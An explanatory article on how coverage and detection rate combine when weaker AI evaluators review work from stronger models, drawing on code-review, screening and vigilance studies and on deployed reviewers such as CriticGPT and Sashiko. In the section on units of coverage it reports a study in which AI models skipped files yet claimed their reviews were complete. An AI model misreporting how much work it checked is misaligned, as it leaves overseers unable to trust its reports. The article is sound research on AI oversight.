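# Breadth versus depth in AI evaluation: what exhaustive checking catches and what it misses

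## What breadth and depth mean in review

Review means having someone or something other than the author check finished work. One reviewer can do better than another by checking more of the work (breadth) or by noticing more in each part (depth). The distinction matters for AI because language models now write code and reports faster than people can read them, while another model, often a cheaper and less capable one, can read them all.

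Suppose that a strong AI model writes a thousand changes to a company's software, and that one expert has a day to check them. At twelve minutes a change, the expert gets through forty. A weaker model can read all thousand in the same day, but it understands each of them less well. Suppose also that fifty of the changes contain one bug each. (The numbers are invented.)

The model that wrote the changes is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the next action or output. The weaker model is the *evaluator*, an AI system that looks for flaws in work done by a policy or a person. An evaluator that returns a verdict on a whole answer, such as "correct" or "incorrect", is a *judge*.

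*Coverage* is the share of items that a reviewer examines, which is 4% for the expert and 100% for the evaluator. *Detection rate* is the chance that a reviewer who examines a flaw recognises and reports it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gives an example of a bug that is easy to miss. A Python function should open files only inside a directory called "/safedir", and checks this by testing whether the file's path begins with those characters. A path into a directory called "/safedir2" also passes the test. An expert in file handling who opens that change will probably spot the problem, while a weak evaluator may well judge the line correct. The expert's advantage is *depth*, a higher detection rate on the same item that comes from knowledge, context or reasoning. The evaluator's advantage is *breadth*, or higher coverage, because it examines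 every change and the expert has only a 4% chance of opening this one.

Suppose the evaluator files sixty reports and twenty point to real bugs. Its *recall*, the share of all existing flaws that it reports, is twenty out of fifty, or 40%. Its *precision*, the share of its reports that are right, is one in three, and the other forty reports are *false alarms*. The expert will on average have encountered two of the fifty bugs. Finding both without a false alarm would give the expert perfect precision and a recall of 4%.

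Somebody still has to sort the sixty reports. This is quick when there is an *oracle*, meaning anything that settles whether a result is right, such as a crash, a test, a specification or a reference answer. A trial run on a file in "/safedir2" is enough to check the path bug. There may be no oracle for a complaint that a change makes the code harder to maintain.

### Why people check only part of the work

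Code changes often go unreviewed, though the expert's forty out of a thousand is an extreme case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses public code from 224 organisations. About 80% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) without traces of AI had at least one formal review by someone other than the author. For "fleet operators", developers who run many AI agents at once, the rate was below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the gap predates the agents.

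Counting formal reviews can also overstate coverage, because a review may be a single click. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. The load on each reviewer doubled, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. The rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat, so any harm from less careful reading did not show up in those measures. At Anthropic, 16% of pull requests drew substantive comments before the company put AI reviewers on nearly all of them, according to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. That figure comes from a vendor's product announcement, and some of the changes without comments will have been fine.

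People who cannot read everything read a sample, sometimes without meaning to. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) gave 106 participants, most of them software developers, a code change with two planted bugs in different files, and randomized which of the two files came first and which came last. When the file with a mishandled corner case came first, 34 of 56 participants found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 when it came last. The difference for the other bug, a missing "break" statement, was in the same direction but could easily be due to chance (26 of 50 found it when its file came first, and 24 of 56 when it came last). Thirty participants found neither bug. Participants kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, yet about three quarters thought position had made no difference to what they found.

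The effect on finished software looks smaller than this experiment might suggest. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and found that each additional file cut the odds of any one file getting a comment by about 8.7%. But the share of files that later needed a bug fix rose only from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth. Files with more comments were no less likely to need fixing, perhaps because reviewers comment most on difficult code.

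Reviewers miss many errors even in a single short document. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers of the medical journal BMJ three test papers, each planted with nine major and five minor methodological errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed that the randomisation was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Training helped only slightly. *The Peer Review Process* describes a similar experiment from 1998, in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five.

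These trials measure recall, so they don't distinguish a reviewer who skimmed the methods section from one who read it closely and saw nothing wrong. An exhaustive evaluator with no special insight would make up only for the skimming. A study by McAleese and colleagues helps somewhat to separate the two. They paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review short pieces of code with planted bugs. The contractors spent about fifty minutes on each piece and still caught fewer bugs than the AI models did, even though the people who planted the bugs had been asked to choose ones that a model missed at least once in three tries. After reading the human reviews, McAleese and colleagues attributed most of the shortfall to the contractors writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, then to the difficulty of some bugs. The leading cause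 looks like a lack of breadth within a single piece of code. Coverage therefore depends on the unit being counted, because a reviewer can open every change and still pass over many of the lines. McAleese and colleagues concede that some people could surely have beaten the models of 2024; the contractors were a sample of the experienced workforce that OpenAI actually used.

### Rare targets and long sessions

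Most code changes are sound, and that makes the bad ones harder to catch. The best evidence comes from medicine. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic were each found by all six readers in the laboratory. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, so rarity was not the only difference, though one would expect people to try harder with real patients than with test cases.

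When targets become rare, the main change is that searchers become less willing to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Psychologists distinguish a searcher's sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from everything else, from the criterion, how much evidence the searcher wants before reporting a target. When targets became rare, the criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards reporting nothing, while sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift is probably smaller, since the less precise studies gave the more extreme results. The shift was also larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, which seldom happens in real review work.

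Detection rate, as defined above, includes the decision to report, so it falls as flaws become rarer, even if the reviewer is just as able to see them. A reviewer who lowers the threshold for reporting catches some of the missed flaws but also raises more false alarms. Particular kinds of flaw are rarer than flaws in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for 78 kinds of illegal item in a game spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

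The evidence is weaker for the common belief that reviewers get worse as a session goes on, at least when they set their own pace. The belief goes back to Mackworth's experiments from 1948 onwards, in which observers watching for brief signals detected fewer of them as time passed. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews this history. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same decline in 360 experts who screened more than a million women. The share of cancers they found did not fall over as many as 200 women's mammograms without a long break. By the end, they called back fewer women for further tests (3.24%, against 4.66% at the start) and took 55 seconds per case instead of 74. An earlier Norwegian study did see a small drop in cancers found. Code reviewers also set their own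 pace, so a shortage of hours is a much better argument for an exhaustive machine than tiredness is.

### Three senses of "weaker"

An evaluator can be weaker than the policy in the sense that it could not have produced the work, such as the thousand changes in the example. This kind of weakness does not necessarily matter much. Training from human feedback, where a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, relies on raters who could not easily have written the best answer themselves.

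It can also mean that the evaluator reasons less well about work it has read. For example, it may read a change that lets two processes write to the same record but fail to work out what happens when they do so at once. Weaker reasoning directly lowers the detection rate, but a verdict alone can hide the problem, because a judge that guesses will sometimes be right. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores models on whether the verdict is right and whether the error the model names is the one a human expert marked. Some of its material consists of arguments that classify a program correctly but misidentify what is wrong with it.

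An evaluator may also be weaker because it has less time or less information, as when it sees the changed lines but not the rest of the program. Researchers have sometimes created this handicap on purpose. In early experiments on debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, the judges answered questions about short stories they had not been allowed to read. Such a handicap has little to do with ability, and more access or more time can remove it. An expert with one day to review a thousand changes is the weaker reviewer in this sense, so an experiment that compares a hurried person with an unhurried model partly measures the effect of time pressure.

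### When checking is easier than producing

A weaker evaluator has a chance because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, while checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Adding two digits to the number makes the search roughly ten times as long and the multiplication only slightly longer.

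This example is so favourable because the answer is itself a short proof. By contrast, a single bad input can refute the claim that a program has no security hole, but a reviewer who wants to be sure the claim is true must consider everything the program could receive. That may take at least as much understanding as writing the program did. A bug report is often closer to the factorisation, because once the evaluator supplies an input that makes the program fail, anyone can run the program on it, however hard the input was to find.

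In other cases, the reviewer lacks the knowledge needed to find the fault. The path check in the "/safedir" function is a single line, but a reader who does not think of similarly named directories will miss the fault, however carefully they read. McAleese and colleagues expected in 2024 that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to judge models' output reliably, and Recchia and colleagues observe that specialists often find AI solutions difficult to verify. Some work, such as an essay or a research plan, also has no agreed standard to check against.

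Whether a weaker but exhaustive evaluator is useful depends on whether its greater coverage makes up for its lower detection rate, which varies by kind of flaw. This can be tested on a batch of work with known flaws. The expert reviews the batch for a fixed number of hours, the evaluator reads all of it, and someone counts the flaws and false alarms each reports for each kind of flaw. The kinds need separate counts because recall is roughly coverage multiplied by detection rate. Full coverage can make a 10% detection rate valuable, but an evaluator that cannot detect a kind of flaw will miss every instance even if it reads everything.

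The choice of known flaws also affects the result. McAleese and colleagues used one set of bugs that contractors had planted and another that human raters had noticed in a model's ordinary output. The planted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average, but they were not the model's own mistakes. The natural bugs were easier to spot, as expected, since a person had already caught them. Neither set can include natural bugs that every rater missed.

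## How coverage and detection combine

A reviewer can report a flaw only after examining the place where it sits and recognising it. Suppose that a batch of work contains *F* flaws of one kind, that a reviewer examines a share *c* of the batch, and that the reviewer's detection rate for this kind is *d*. If the flaws lie evenly across the batch, the reviewer comes across *c* × *F* of them and reports *d* × *c* × *F*. Dividing by *F* gives the recall:

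recall = coverage × detection rate

A reviewer who examines half of the work and reports 60% of the flaws in that half therefore has a recall of 30%.

Flaws may be spread unevenly, so coverage should be measured as the share of flaws in the changes a reviewer examines. If the riskiest fifth of the changes contains half of the flaws, a reviewer who checks only that fifth has 50% coverage. Detection rate also depends on whether the reviewer reports the flaws it notices. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI code reviewers, the small model Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches (proposed fixes) at its high-effort setting, even though it named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Someone who looked only at the verdicts would count all 28 as misses.

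*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage and detection separately. The researchers asked twelve AI models to review collections of files with planted defects, and logged which lines each model read. The models reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Overall they reported about half of the defects, which implies that they had read the evidence for about 60%. At these rates, reading everything would have raised the share of defects reported from 50% to about 83%, while perfect detection in the lines they read would have raised it only to about 60%. However, the detection rate was bound to be high, because the researchers had checked beforehand that a model could report every defect when it saw only the relevant files.

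### The break-even condition

An evaluator finds more flaws of a given kind than a human expert when its coverage times its detection rate is the larger product. Rearranged, the condition is:

evaluator's detection rate ÷ expert's detection rate > expert's coverage ÷ evaluator's coverage

An evaluator that reads all of the work will catch more problems than an expert who reads 20% of it, as long as the evaluator's detection rate is more than a fifth of the expert's. If the expert also has time to read everything, the evaluator needs a higher detection rate than the expert to catch more.

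Doctors face the same trade-off in screening for bowel cancer, where coverage is the share of invited people who take the test. *Does CT colonography have a role for population-based colorectal cancer screening?* cites an Australian study in which a stool test found advanced growths in 3.3 of every 100 people who took it, but in only 1.3 of every 100 who were invited. Colonoscopy, a camera inspection of the bowel, is more sensitive than a stool test, but fewer people may agree to it. COLONPREV, a Spanish trial, offered 57,000 people one or the other. *Effective Colorectal Cancer Screening* (Brenner and Hoffmeister, 2026) reports that 39.4% of the stool-test group took that test, while 20.1% of the colonoscopy group had a colonoscopy. At those rates, the stool test would find as many cancers as colonoscopy if its detection rate were slightly more than half as high. *What is confirmed in colorectal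 cancer screening?* reports that after ten years, 0.24% of the stool-test group and 0.22% of the colonoscopy group had died of bowel cancer, and the stool test met the trial's standard for being no worse.

It helped that the programme offered the stool test every two years and that people who test positive are usually sent for a colonoscopy. The cheap test is therefore mainly needed to identify who should have the better one. The result also depends on how many people accept each offer. In another trial, 60.7% of the Norwegians who were offered a colonoscopy had one. If colonoscopy had that uptake, a stool test taken by 39.4% of people would need a higher detection rate than colonoscopy to find as many cancers.

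### A worked example with three kinds of flaw

Detection rates differ most between flaws that take different kinds of knowledge to spot. A *local slip* is visible in the passage that contains it. In one bug from *First Come First Served*, the documentation listed a 10% discount for customers at levels 2 to 4, but the code just below it left out level 2. A *context flaw* shows up only when compared with something elsewhere in the project, as when this code returns the discount as "10" and the billing code expects "0.1". A reviewer can spot a *purpose flaw* only by knowing what the work is for. The code and the documentation may agree even though the company meant the discount only for customers who renew and never wrote that down.

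Suppose a thousand changes contain 100 flaws: 60 local slips, 30 context flaws and 10 purpose flaws. An expert reads a random 20% of the changes, with detection rates of 0.9 for local slips, 0.7 for context flaws and 0.6 for purpose flaws. An AI evaluator reads every change, with rates of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 respectively.

| Kind of flaw | Number | Expert finds | Evaluator finds | Found by at least one |
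|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local slip | 60 | 60 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 10.8 | 60 × 1 × 0.6 = 36 | 40.3 |
| Context flaw | 30 | 30 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 4.2 | 30 × 1 × 0.2 = 6 | 9.4 |
| Purpose flaw | 10 | 10 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 10 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 1.2 |
| All | 100 | 16.2 | 42 | 50.9 |

The last column assumes that the two reviewers miss flaws independently. For local slips, the expert misses 82% and the evaluator 40%, so both miss 0.82 × 0.4, or 32.8%, and together they find the other 67.2%. The assumption hardly matters here. Even if the expert found everything the evaluator found in the 200 shared changes, the pair would still find 49.8 flaws, the expert's 16.2 plus the evaluator's 33.6 in the other 800 changes. Correlated errors matter more when one evaluator rereads the same work, because it tends to miss the same flaws.

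The evaluator finds more than twice as many flaws as the expert, but its lead varies by kind of flaw. The expert would have to read 667 changes to match it on local slips, but only 286 to match it on context flaws. The evaluator finds none of the ten purpose flaws, so a team that looked only at the totals might drop the expert and miss all ten. Keeping the expert would help only a little, since the expert misses 8.8 of them. Choosing which changes the expert reads would help more. If the expert's 200 changes contained half of the flaws of each kind, the expert would find 40.5 flaws, almost as many as the evaluator.

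The detection rates are invented, and the expert's are probably too high. In *First Come First Served*, only about half of the participants found each of the two planted bugs, although both were local mistakes in a change of five short files. An evaluator's rate can be near zero in practice. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), three AI reviewers examined changes to the files that instruct coding agents and recovered between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised.

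Two studies measure local slips and context flaws more closely. In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had engineers label 1,505 issues in code changes by what a reviewer must see to raise them. The changed lines were enough for 754 issues, 518 required the rest of the file, and 233 required other parts of the project. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) sorted 350 pull requests similarly and classified 66.3% as needing only the changed lines. Neither scheme has a separate class for purpose flaws.

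The late-2025 models that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse on issues that required more context, but the drop was less steep than in the example. Shown only the changed lines with a title and description, the coding model Qwen3-Coder found 33.8% of the issues visible in those lines, 22.6% of those that required the file and 17.6% of those that required the wider project. GPT-5.2 found 50.7%, 43.8% and 42.9%, respectively. Because GPT-5.2 found so many issues that supposedly required code it could not see, some of the labels are probably too strict. The set also favours AI reviewers, because 1,114 of its issues started out as comments by AI models, including the ones tested.

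More context did not reliably help. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an agent that could open other files, the share of project-level issues it found fell from 38.6% to 13.8%, and the share of local issues it found fell from 45.8% to 12.0%. It also wrote far fewer comments, but a much larger share of them were right. All eight models that Kumar tested scored lower when the prompt included surrounding code, though the prompts had room for only a few pages of it.

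### Severity weights

Counting flaws gives a misspelt label and a wrong price equal weight. A severity weight corrects this by multiplying each flaw found by how much it matters. If local slips and context flaws have a weight of 1 and purpose flaws have a weight of *w*, the expert scores 10.8 + 4.2 + 1.2*w* = 15 + 1.2*w*, and the evaluator still scores 42. The expert scores higher when *w* exceeds 22.5. At a weight of 30, for example, the expert scores 51 and the evaluator 42.

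A weight of 22.5 means that if a local slip takes an hour to fix after release, a purpose flaw takes almost three working days. That is plausible for a discount that went to the wrong customers for a month. Raising the weight of context flaws to 3 helps the evaluator, which finds more of them, so the purpose-flaw weight at which the expert wins rises to 25.5.

Common severity scales do not separate flaws this widely. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that search for security holes, uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, with scores from 0 to 10, alongside recall. If a purpose flaw scored 9 on such a scale, a local slip would have to score below 0.4 for the expert to win. *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (2026) compares several ways of turning severity labels into a risk score for a computer system. With roughly linear weights, many minor findings could inflate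 the score of a system that had no severe ones, so the paper favours weights that rise much more steeply with severity. Because the choice of weights can decide which reviewer wins, a team should settle the weights before it counts the finds. It also has to subtract a penalty for false alarms, which the example leaves out.

Some evaluators find severe flaws more often than milder ones. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 real defects from open-source projects. After criticising and revising their own reviews, GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the high-severity defects and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones, and GPT-5-mini found 48.8% and 26.0%. Two smaller open-weight models showed no clear difference. Weighting defects by severity would therefore favour the stronger evaluators here. But Pereira and colleagues had used a model to remove defects that a reviewer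 could not infer from the code itself, which would exclude most purpose flaws, severe or not.

### Units of coverage

The evaluator in the example reads every change, but real evaluators often skip some of the material they are assigned. Smyth and colleagues asked models to review whole collections of files that fitted within the models' input limits. In 67.9% of runs, the model left at least one file unopened, and in only 19.3% did it read every line. Even among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. More than half of the incomplete reviews included an explicit claim to be complete, so a log of what the evaluator opened is a better measure of coverage than the evaluator's own account. Telling models to delegate parts of the review to copies of themselves generally raised the number of complete runs.

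Even text that a model has received in full may get little attention. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) gave models up to GPT-4o whole files with known security holes, and the models tended to miss holes near the end of long files. Cutting the files into pieces and adjusting the size of the pieces raised recall by over 37% on average. However, these models are old by now, and cutting up a file turns any flaw that spans two pieces into a context flaw. Human attention is also hard to measure. Rahman and colleagues point out that a reviewer who leaves no comments on a file may have read it or skipped it.

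Software testers usually count the lines that their tests run, but this is a weak measure because a test can run a line without checking the result. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compared line coverage with the share of small, deliberately added bugs that AI-written tests caught, and found a correlation of only 0.11. Almost all of the tests ran nearly every line, which left little variation in coverage to correlate with bug detection. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also found mostly weak correlations, though they were higher when it compared averages for whole models. Counting the inputs tested is stricter, but a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, too many to test them all.

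For documents, the natural unit to check is the claim, and even a short passage can contain many. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) split 10,000 short passages into 89,300 facts, about nine per passage. The evidence for a claim may also lie outside the document. One expert in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) said that an AI reviewer of a scientific paper had found a problem in the raw code, which a human reviewer would not have opened.

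Machine speed matters most when the unit is a pair of statements, as in a search for contradictions. Each of *n* statements can conflict with *n* − 1 others, so counting each pair once, a full check takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 499,500 for a thousand statements. At a minute each, one person would need about four working years, while a hundred copies of a model that take a second each would finish in under an hour and a half. An expert who reads 200 of the thousand statements and remembers them all can compare 19,900 pairs, or 4%. The share of pairs covered is roughly the square of the share of statements read, so an evaluator that checks every pair needs only a twenty-fifth of the expert's detection rate to find as many contradictions as the expert, compared with a fifth when the unit is a single statement. Many context flaws are mismatches between two places, like the discount code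 and the billing code. An evaluator that reads each of the thousand changes separately doesn't compare any pairs, even though it covers every change.

At a large enough scale, machines cannot compare every pair either. Estimates by Semnani and colleagues imply that the English Wikipedia contains about 2.4 billion facts, or nearly three billion billion pairs. Checking them all at a billion comparisons a second would take about ninety years. Their system, CLAIRE, instead searches for passages that might contradict a given fact and compares only those. It flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed that 23 of those, or 3.3% of the sample, contradicted something else in Wikipedia. The true share may be higher, because CLAIRE cannot catch a contradiction if its search doesn't find the other passage. In a small trial, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies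 per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines and other tools of their choice.

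## Reading every code change

The evaluator in the worked example was invented, but several organisations now use AI to review all the code their developers submit, so there is evidence of what such a reviewer finds.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early AI reviewer, caught more planted bugs than paid contractors did in a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues. It received a programming question and a model's answer, and returned comments attached to quoted lines. Most of its training data was code in which contractors had planted a bug and described it, so that raters could check whether a critique had found the real problem. On code with a model's own mistakes, raters preferred model-written critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases. But each answer was self-contained, while a change to a real project can be wrong because of code elsewhere in the project.

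### From a change to a comment

Newer reviewers are agents, so the model can search files and run commands before it writes anything. In the earlier example, a changed function returns a discount as "10" when the billing code expects "0.1".

The reviewer starts with the *diff*, the list of lines that the change adds and removes, usually with a title and description. It can catch a local slip from the diff alone, but it cannot tell that "10" is wrong.

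It then gathers context from the repository, the project's full collection of files. It searches for every place that uses the function and finds the billing code. Some systems do not leave this step entirely to the model. In Alibaba's OpenCodeReview, according to InfoQ's *Alibaba Open Sources OpenCodeReview for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), a fixed program selects the files, bundles them and matches them to rules, and an AI agent analyzes them. If the program picks the right files, this could prevent the gaps that Smyth and colleagues found when models chose which files to open.

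With the relevant files open, the model flags possible bugs, in this case that the billing code will multiply the price by 10. Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), checks for different kinds of flaw in separate stages. The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* documentation lists seven, which cover the purpose of the change, whether the code matches its description, the order in which the code runs, memory, simultaneous access to the same data, security, and hardware. Checking for these separately should make the reviewer less likely to stop at the first problem, although the documentation doesn't compare this approach with a single general reading.

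A suspicion can still be wrong, since another line might divide the discount by 100. A reviewer that can run code can check by sending a €50 order through the billing function. If the discount comes out at €500, that confirms the bug, and the developer can repeat the test. Sashiko's published stages check suspicions by reading the source code rather than by running it.

Sashiko then merges duplicate concerns, drops those that the code contradicts, estimates the severity of the rest and writes an email reply with remarks under the relevant lines. OpenAI designed its current reviewer to comment only when the likely benefit outweighs the effort of checking the comment and the damage from a false alarm. Developers can instruct it to report more or less.

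OpenAI has compared some of these steps with reading the diff alone. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) had people grade AI reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. When it could also access the repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further. GPT-5 was given repository access and the ability to run code together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

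This seems to conflict with *AACR-Bench*, where an agent that could open other files found fewer of the labelled issues. A larger share of that agent's comments were correct, though, so context reduced false alarms in both studies and only the results on recall differ. The graders may also have made mistakes. Trębacz, in a talk with the same title, said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. Trębacz once took an hour to see that a comment was correct, even though it was about their own code.

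### OpenAI's reviewer in use

By December 2025 the reviewer was checking every pull request inside OpenAI, and since October it had also handled more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. At the pace of the expert in the first example, twelve minutes per change, reviewing 100,000 changes would take 2,500 people an eight-hour day.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote entirely. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. The other 64% of Codex's pull requests could still have had problems, because Trębacz and colleagues had deliberately given up some recall to avoid false alarms. They worry that teams will treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety, and Trębacz said in the talk that people were already starting to do so.

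The share of comments that lead to an edit is only a rough measure of precision, because authors may ignore a correct comment when they are busy or make a harmless edit to satisfy the reviewer. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing the fault. It cites a deployment at the appliance maker Beko, where developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, and one at Google, where authors dealt with 7.5% of all reviewer comments by applying a machine-suggested edit. The two percentages count different events, so comparing them does little to show which reviewer is better.

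None of these rates measures recall, because nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers missed. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, but they give no figure. The seven-point gap between Codex's code and human code is also hard to interpret. The reviewer may be wrong more often about Codex's code, or people who had Codex write their code may be less inclined to revise it.

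OpenAI's budget experiment is more directly relevant to weaker evaluators. Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so the reviewer is no less capable than the writer, but it can have less time. The researchers started with issues in OpenAI's own code that an earlier AI reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed. They then had GPT-5.1-Codex review the code with different budgets of tokens, the word fragments that a model produces as it reasons, and counted how many of those issues it found.

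The reviewer found a large share of the severe issues even when it used a small fraction of the tokens the writer had used. This fits the earlier point that checking is often easier than producing, since the reviewer needs only a few good guesses about how a change might fail. A larger token budget mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. On code written by Codex, however, recall was lower and fell faster as the token budget shrank, possibly because Codex had already removed the bugs that a quick look would reveal.

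The test set contained only issues that people had already confirmed. If the reviewer found a new bug with a larger budget, that bug did not count toward its score. The set also began as the output of an earlier AI reviewer, so it probably contains few of the flaws that such models tend to miss. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an AI reviewer with a small budget can find much of what it would find with a large one, but it cannot show how either would compare with an expert.

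### Bugs that people had missed

Sashiko, an AI system that reviews Linux kernel changes, provides a test using bugs that no AI reviewer had selected. Roman Gushchin, an engineer at Google, announced it in March 2026. Gushchin (2026) writes in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* that it reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others.

When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" line that names the earlier change responsible. To test Sashiko, its developers took the latest 1,000 fixes with such a line, unfiltered. Running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs. The Linux Foundation's documentation puts false alarms "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most of them as debatable. It also warns that a second run on the same patch may find different bugs.

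The documentation describes this result as "in some sense" above the human level, because all of these bugs had passed human review. But the sample includes only bugs that human reviewers missed, so their score on it has to be zero. It leaves out the bugs they caught before the patch went in, and nobody has checked how many of those Sashiko would have found.

A little algebra shows how much depends on the absent bugs. Let *h* be the share of all submitted bugs that human reviewers catch, and *s* the share of those caught bugs that Sashiko would also find. If it finds 53.6% of the bugs that people miss, then

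Sashiko's overall recall = *h* × *s* + (1 − *h*) × 0.536

Suppose *s* is 70%. If people catch 80% of all bugs, Sashiko catches about 67%, but if people catch only 40%, Sashiko catches about 60%. Together they catch about 91% of the bugs in the first case and 72% in the second, more than either catches alone. The kernel test is strong evidence that people and Sashiko complement each other, whichever finds more overall.

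The 53.6% could be too high if the model's training data included the fixes. Kernel fixes are public, and their descriptions usually explain what was wrong. A model trained on such a description might recognise the faulty patch without working out the fault. Choosing the latest fixes reduces this risk, but the documentation does not compare their dates with the end of Gemini's training data. The cleanest sample would be bugs whose fixes appeared after training ended. Sashiko can also read related changes from the project's history, so a careful test has to hide everything that came after the patch under review.

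Experience on the mailing list suggests that at least some of the findings are useful. In a message quoted in Gushchin's reply of March 2026, Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at Oracle, planned to fix bugs that Sashiko had reported in his own patches. The discussion, which Stoakes (2026) resumed in April, also covered how to improve detection. Giving Sashiko a short list of concepts that are hard to grasp from the code of a particular part of the kernel can help it find more bugs and raise fewer false alarms. In effect, the maintainers of that part supply some of the depth that the model lacks. Other developers objected to the tool. In July, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, intervened and called AI "clearly a useful" tool, according to *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (Ferreira, 2026).

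### What people and AI reviewers comment on

In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) set out to measure something close to the missing quantity *s*, the share of problems found by human reviewers that an AI reviewer would also find. They started with 1,313 comments that human reviewers had made on open-source pull requests, and removed questions, praise and anything else that a test could not check. For each remaining comment, a model wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed on code that addressed the comment. After further checks, 234 tests on 184 pull requests remained.

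Each AI tool then reviewed the original pull requests, and a separate coding agent revised the code based on the tool's comments. If the test passed afterwards, the tool had evidently raised the same concern as the human reviewer. Some tests run the code and check its behaviour, and the others check whether the source text contains a particular change.

| Tool | Comments per pull request | Behaviour tests passed (of 42) | Source-text tests passed (of 192) | All tests passed |
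|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

Together the four tools passed 41.5% of the tests. Human reviewers score 100% only because every test began as a human comment and the researchers discarded any test that the coding agent could not pass when guided by that comment. Sashiko's selection worked the opposite way, so human reviewers were bound to score zero.

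The tools scored low, but most of their comments may still have been useful. Two of the researchers examined 92 of them, from six pull requests, and judged 84% useful. Some of the tests are also strict. In one case, a human reviewer wanted to replace a text field limited to 200 characters with an unlimited one. Claude Code noticed that the limit was too short but suggested raising it to 400, so it failed. On the tests of behaviour, Codex did as well as Claude Code while making about a quarter as many comments, although there were only 42 of these tests, too few to detect a modest difference.

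If *s* for kernel bugs were 38.1%, the best score on behaviour, people would find more bugs than Sashiko as long as they caught over about 46% of all bugs. Participants in *First Come First Served* found each planted bug only about half of the time, which is close to that threshold, so the kernel result is compatible with either people or Sashiko being ahead. This is only a rough illustration, since it combines different projects and tools.

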